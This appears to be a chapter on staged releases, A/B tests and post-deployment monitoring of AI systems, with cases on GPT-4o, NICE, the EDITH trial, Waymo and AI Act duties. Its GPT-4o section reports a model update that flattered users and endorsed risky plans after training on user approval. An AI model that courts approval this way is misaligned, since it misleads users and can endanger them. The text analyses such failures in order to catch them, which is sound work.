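The first stage can reveal only a gross failure, but it does so while few people have the new model. A 30-fold rise in dangerous replies would produce about three in a day, compared with 3,000 if everyone had the new model. The later stages are meant to reveal smaller changes. If the rate has doubled and the company needs three days to notice and restore the previous model, users will receive about 30 extra dangerous replies at the 10% stage and 300 after a full release.

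The company should choose the users at random, because volunteers tend to be more experienced and more forgiving. Each wait has to be long enough for the slowest check to finish. If doctors take two days to review the conversations that software has flagged, the company will learn nothing about dangerous advice from a one-day wait. A full week also covers the weekend, when people may ask different questions.

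Before each increase, someone compares the new model with the old one on measures such as dangerous replies, complaints and response times. The company sets these measures and their limits in advance. The person making the comparison needs the authority to refuse the increase.

The company should also keep the old model running until the last stage is over, and practise switching back to it. Some effects will remain after the switch. A patient may already have followed the new version's advice, or the new version may have saved records in a format that the old one can't read.

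### How live comparisons work and mislead

A staged release resembles an A/B test because some users have the new version while the rest have the old one. To make it a proper test, the company assigns people at random, keeps each person on the same version, and compares the two groups over the same days. A busy news week or a school holiday then affects both groups equally.

The analyst should check the size of the groups before looking at the results. If 5% of a million users should have the new version but only 48,000 appear in the data, the shortfall of 2,000 is too large to be due to chance. The new version may be crashing before it records anything, in which case the users with the worst experience are missing from the comparison.

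Even a correctly run comparison can mislead if the company judges the versions by user approval. Some users who tell a chatbot that they plan to stop taking their medicine will give a thumbs up to a reply that calls this brave and a thumbs down to one that tells them to see a doctor. Most conversations carry no such risk, so a version that pleases 99 users and endangers one can easily get a higher average rating than a safer one.

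How much people use a system is just as ambiguous. A longer conversation may mean that the answers were interesting, or that the early ones were useless and the user had to keep asking. In 2012, Ron Kohavi and his colleagues at Microsoft described a bug in the Bing search engine that gave users very poor results. Searches per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements.

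A company can reduce this problem by also measuring whether users got what they needed, for example by checking whether a sample of the advice was correct. It should also keep a small group of users on the old version for months, because some effects, such as dependence on a chatbot, appear only after most A/B tests have ended.

### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Developers call this sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

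The company had tested the update in several ways, which it describes in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

| Check before release | What it covered | What it suggested about the update |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good results |
| Safety tests | Mainly malicious users, and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | No specific test for sycophancy |
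| Hands-on use by experts | How the model felt to talk to | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs up or down, preferences between replies, amount of use | Users liked it |

OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' negative impressions of an update should outweigh its good metrics. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI had used the same kind of measure in training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One of them rewarded the model for the kind of reply users had given a thumbs up. OpenAI thinks this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A model trained to earn users' approval should do well on a test that measures approval, so the result couldn't show whether the replies deserved it.

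OpenAI could have checked the testers' doubts with a small experiment. Its staff could have written conversations in which a user proposes a bad plan, given them to the old and new versions, and asked raters whether each reply endorsed the plan, without telling them which version wrote it. If the old version endorsed the plan 10% of the time and the new one 25%, about 100 conversations per version would have given an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

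The release was also too fast to be much of a test. OpenAI went from the first users to all of them in about a day, then watched feedback for two more. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The monitoring and rollback therefore worked reasonably well, but by then the update had reached every user. If OpenAI had released it to only 1% of users for a week, the average rating would still have been flattering, but complaints from among those several million people might have alerted the company.

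OpenAI admitted in its first statement, copied into the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to test for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones. It also planned to offer some versions to volunteers first. Volunteers can describe what bothers them in much more detail than a thumbs down gives, but they don't represent ordinary users.

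By 2026, OpenAI researchers were also replaying real conversations through unreleased models to predict misbehaviour. This works better than an A/B test for a fault like sycophancy because it doesn't rely on users to object, but someone still has to decide to count sycophancy. Other developers have added different checks. Beam looks for signs that the model recognises a test, and Google uses both clinicians and users as raters.

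### Adoption for a limited period

A health service can also adopt a product temporarily and require its maker to collect evidence. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, has a version of this called early-use assessment. It covers products that already have regulatory approval but need more evidence to support wider use, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI*.

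On 23 October 2026 NICE published draft guidance on software that highlights possible prostate cancer on MRI scans. Under the draft, the NHS could use five products for two years: AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR, DeepHealth Prostate, ProstatID, Prostate Intelligence and QP-Prostate. NICE wants more research on two others, hProstate and mdProstate, according to pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use*. Radiologists would still review every scan.

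The two years have yet to begin, although Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) gives the impression that they are already over. NICE had provisionally planned to publish the draft in August and the final guidance on 12 November, so the project is running late.

During the two years, the makers must show how accurate their products are in ordinary use and report the effects on the number of biopsies, waiting times, radiologists' workload and patients' health. The urologist Prabhakar Rajan, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*, warned against treating good performance at finding suspicious areas as evidence that patients do better. Two years is long enough to count biopsies but probably too short to show whether fewer men die, because many prostate cancers grow slowly.

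NICE gave five AI products for colonoscopy a longer period of four years, according to pharmaphorum's *NICE backs five AI tools for bowel cancer screening*. In another of its evidence plans, NICE commits to contacting the companies within six months to confirm that they have arranged to collect the data, and then once a year.

This approach gives patients earlier access to a useful product, and ordinary hospitals provide more realistic evidence than a few enthusiastic research centres. But a company already selling its product has less reason to look for results that could end its sales. Two years of use can also make a product hard to remove, as METR found when developers refused to work without AI. If every hospital starts in the same month, NICE will have to rely mainly on before-and-after comparisons. The NHS could avoid this by randomising the order in which hospitals start.

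### EDITH

The UK is also running EDITH, a much larger randomised trial of commercial products, which will invite nearly 700,000 women who attend breast screening over three years. It had begun recruiting by 4 December 2026, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The first of 30 planned sites is Cambridge University Hospitals.

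pharmaphorum's *UK launches world's largest trial of AI in breast cancer* describes three groups. In the control group, two specialists read each mammogram, as they do now. In another group, AI sorts the mammograms first, and in the third it works alongside a single specialist. If the AI and the human reader disagree, or the AI thinks cancer very likely, a third specialist or a panel decides. At least one radiologist reads every mammogram, and the NHS will change its practice only if AI proves as safe and effective, as 张 (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reports from the University of Cambridge's announcement.

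EDITH will be more than six times the size of MASAI. If the organisers divide 700,000 women equally and 6 in every 1,000 have cancer, each group will include about 1,400 cancers. The trial would then have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 74% to about 78.5% in the share of cancers found at screening. But the trial covers products from several companies. If five products shared each AI group equally, each product would have only about 280 cancers per group, and the trial could reliably detect an improvement for a single product only if it were about 7 percentage points or more. EDITH may therefore show that AI support works in general, but not which product to buy.

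*NHS Launches the World's Largest AI Breast Screening Trial* (Faisal, 2026) reports that women are included in the trial unless they opt out. This would make recruitment much easier than asking each woman to sign a form, and would make the trial more representative. Clear information then becomes essential, because a woman who doesn't notice the leaflet can't opt out.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

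American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stopped for such buses but drove on too early. Waymo explained why in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The cars' software already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With that change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to make room. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release.

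Waymo had introduced the release gradually and deployed it broadly only in mid-September. It found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September. The company knows of 12 police citations linked to the fault between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. With 3,067 vehicles affected, that is roughly one citation for every 13,000 days a car was in operation. At that rate, an early stage with 100 cars would have produced a citation about every four months. The true number of cases was higher, because police don't cite every offence, but a small first stage could still easily have missed the fault. Waymo would have had a better chance of finding it by staging many encounters with a bus on a closed track.

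On 30 October Waymo decided to fix the software ahead of its normal release schedule. After what it called successful validation, it updated the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November.

After documenting 19 incidents, the school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop operating when children travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs the defects office at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked whether Waymo would comply. Waymo refused and said it believed its software updates were sufficient, although the district had reported five more incidents after them, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

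Waymo filed a formal recall in December. It owned all the cars and had already updated their software, so none had to go to a garage. The recall mattered mainly because it put the fault and the repair on record, so the regulator could check whether the repair worked.

### Testing a repair

To test a repair like this, engineers first have to reproduce the fault with the old software, using recordings of the real encounters. If they can't, they may be repairing the wrong thing. They then run the new software on the same recordings and on variations, such as a bus on the other side of the road. They also have to check that the repair hasn't created another fault. For example, a car that never moves for a bus might also fail to move for an ambulance. After that, the company can release the repair in stages and count failures on the road.

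Successfully fixing one cause of a failure can leave other causes in place. In NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote assistant whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Changing the car's prediction software could not have corrected the assistant's answer.

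In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Waymo's 2025 recall had worked (Chen, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the software update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

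Neither statement is enough to tell whether the repair worked. The fault had existed for only about two months before the repair, while the later period may be several times as long. If there were 10 incidents in the first two months and 20 in the next ten, two thirds would have come after the repair, even though the monthly rate had fallen from five to two. The real count is not public. A lack of citations is also weak evidence, because police don't see every offence and schools close for the summer.

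The regulator needs to know what fraction of the time Waymo's cars passed a stopped school bus when they encountered one. Waymo's records can supply the number of encounters. Cameras on Austin's school buses film vehicles that fail to stop, so the school district can independently check the number of failures. Stopping correctly in 3,000 consecutive encounters would rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 1,000.

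A company can often restrict a system while engineers repair it. When Waymo recalled its cars in May 2026 over their behaviour on flooded roads, it had already tightened the weather limits on their operation, but the permanent repair was still in development. NHTSA required a further report once that repair was ready. Waymo could have restricted its cars near Austin's schools in a similar way, losing a few hours' business on school days.

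In November 2026 Waymo issued two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, the problem that had led Waymo to pause freeway driving, and the other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The recalls covered all 4,488 driverless vehicles, and one recall still had no repair at the end of the month (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

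### Legal duties after release

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its lifetime. The provider must have a written plan and "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how the system performs, to judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems.

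The article doesn't require a comparison group or a minimum number of cases, and the provider doesn't have to publish the results. The provider also depends heavily on its customers, because they hold most of the data. In the recruitment example, the logistics company would have to monitor the tool and keep its logs for at least six months. But the start-up needs to know who is still in the job after six months, so the company could lawfully delete a log just as that information becomes available. Their contract should require the company to keep the logs for longer. Police forces don't have to give providers sensitive operational data, which makes facial recognition harder for developers to monitor.

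American rules for medical devices, including AI software, rely more on reports of individual problems. A manufacturer must normally tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days if its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to contribute to one if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer has to act quickly to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must also report such deaths.

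Incident reporting works when a failure is obvious, such as a pump stopping. When software misses a tumour, everyone may assume the tumour was too small to see, so nobody reports anything. The FDA can order studies after release for some higher-risk devices, or make them a condition of approval, but it doesn't require every manufacturer to measure accuracy in use. Article 72 of the EU AI Act is better suited to hidden errors because it requires providers to look for them.

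The US and the EU both let manufacturers plan updates in advance. A 2022 US statute allows the FDA to authorise a plan that describes future changes and how the company will test them, so that the company doesn't have to apply again for each one. The EU's exemption for changes foreseen in the original conformity assessment serves the same purpose. These rules can save time without reducing safety if the plan specifies which test results would stop an update.

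| | Recruitment tool in an Article 60 test | The same tool after release, from December 2027 | AI medical device on sale in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to the use of AI | Required | Not required by the Act | Not required by the device rules |
| Measuring performance | As set out in the approved plan | Under the provider's own monitoring plan | Complaints and incidents; studies if the FDA requires them |
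| Longest time to report a death | 10 days | 10 days | Normally 30 days |
| End date | Six months, plus up to six more | None | None |

The UK is moving towards more continuous supervision. In October 2026 its government accepted all 44 recommendations in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), including monitoring after deployment and authorisation in stages, according to pharmaphorum.

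### Who loses protection at release

A job applicant has fewer rights under the AI Act after release than during a registered test. During the test, the start-up must ask for consent, and the applicant can withdraw and have their data deleted. After release, the employer doesn't need consent under the Act, so an applicant who dislikes the tool may have to apply somewhere else. From December 2027 the employer will have to tell applicants that it uses the tool, and the Act also lets them ask for an explanation of a decision that was based on the tool and significantly affected them. People scanned by the police lose even more protection after release, because a test without their consent must have no negative effect on them, whereas officers using a released system can stop them. Bystanders such as cyclists have little protection during a test or after release.

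The main argument for this difference is that a released system should already have been shown to meet the Act's requirements, while a test involves more uncertainty. Requiring consent for every AI system in ordinary use would also be unworkable. A hospital, for example, can't easily keep a separate waiting list for everyone who objects to its scheduling software. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, and most Annex III systems will have to be listed in a public database, whereas entries for field tests are closed to the public by default.

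But a system that meets the requirements can still cause rare harms, and release exposes far more people to them. An update can also bring back much of the uncertainty that the test removed, as it did for Waymo. The argument is particularly weak before December 2027, because until then a company can sell a recruitment tool without showing that it meets any of the high-risk requirements.

For most systems, it is reasonable to stop requiring individual consent at release, but much harder to justify dropping a test's other safeguards. For the first year, and after every major update, a provider could still be required to state what result would count as failure, compare the system with current practice, and let someone outside the company see the data and pause the system. This would cost a small company money, but it could share the cost by pooling data from its customers, which it needs to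 do anyway to find a harm that occurs once in 50,000 cases.
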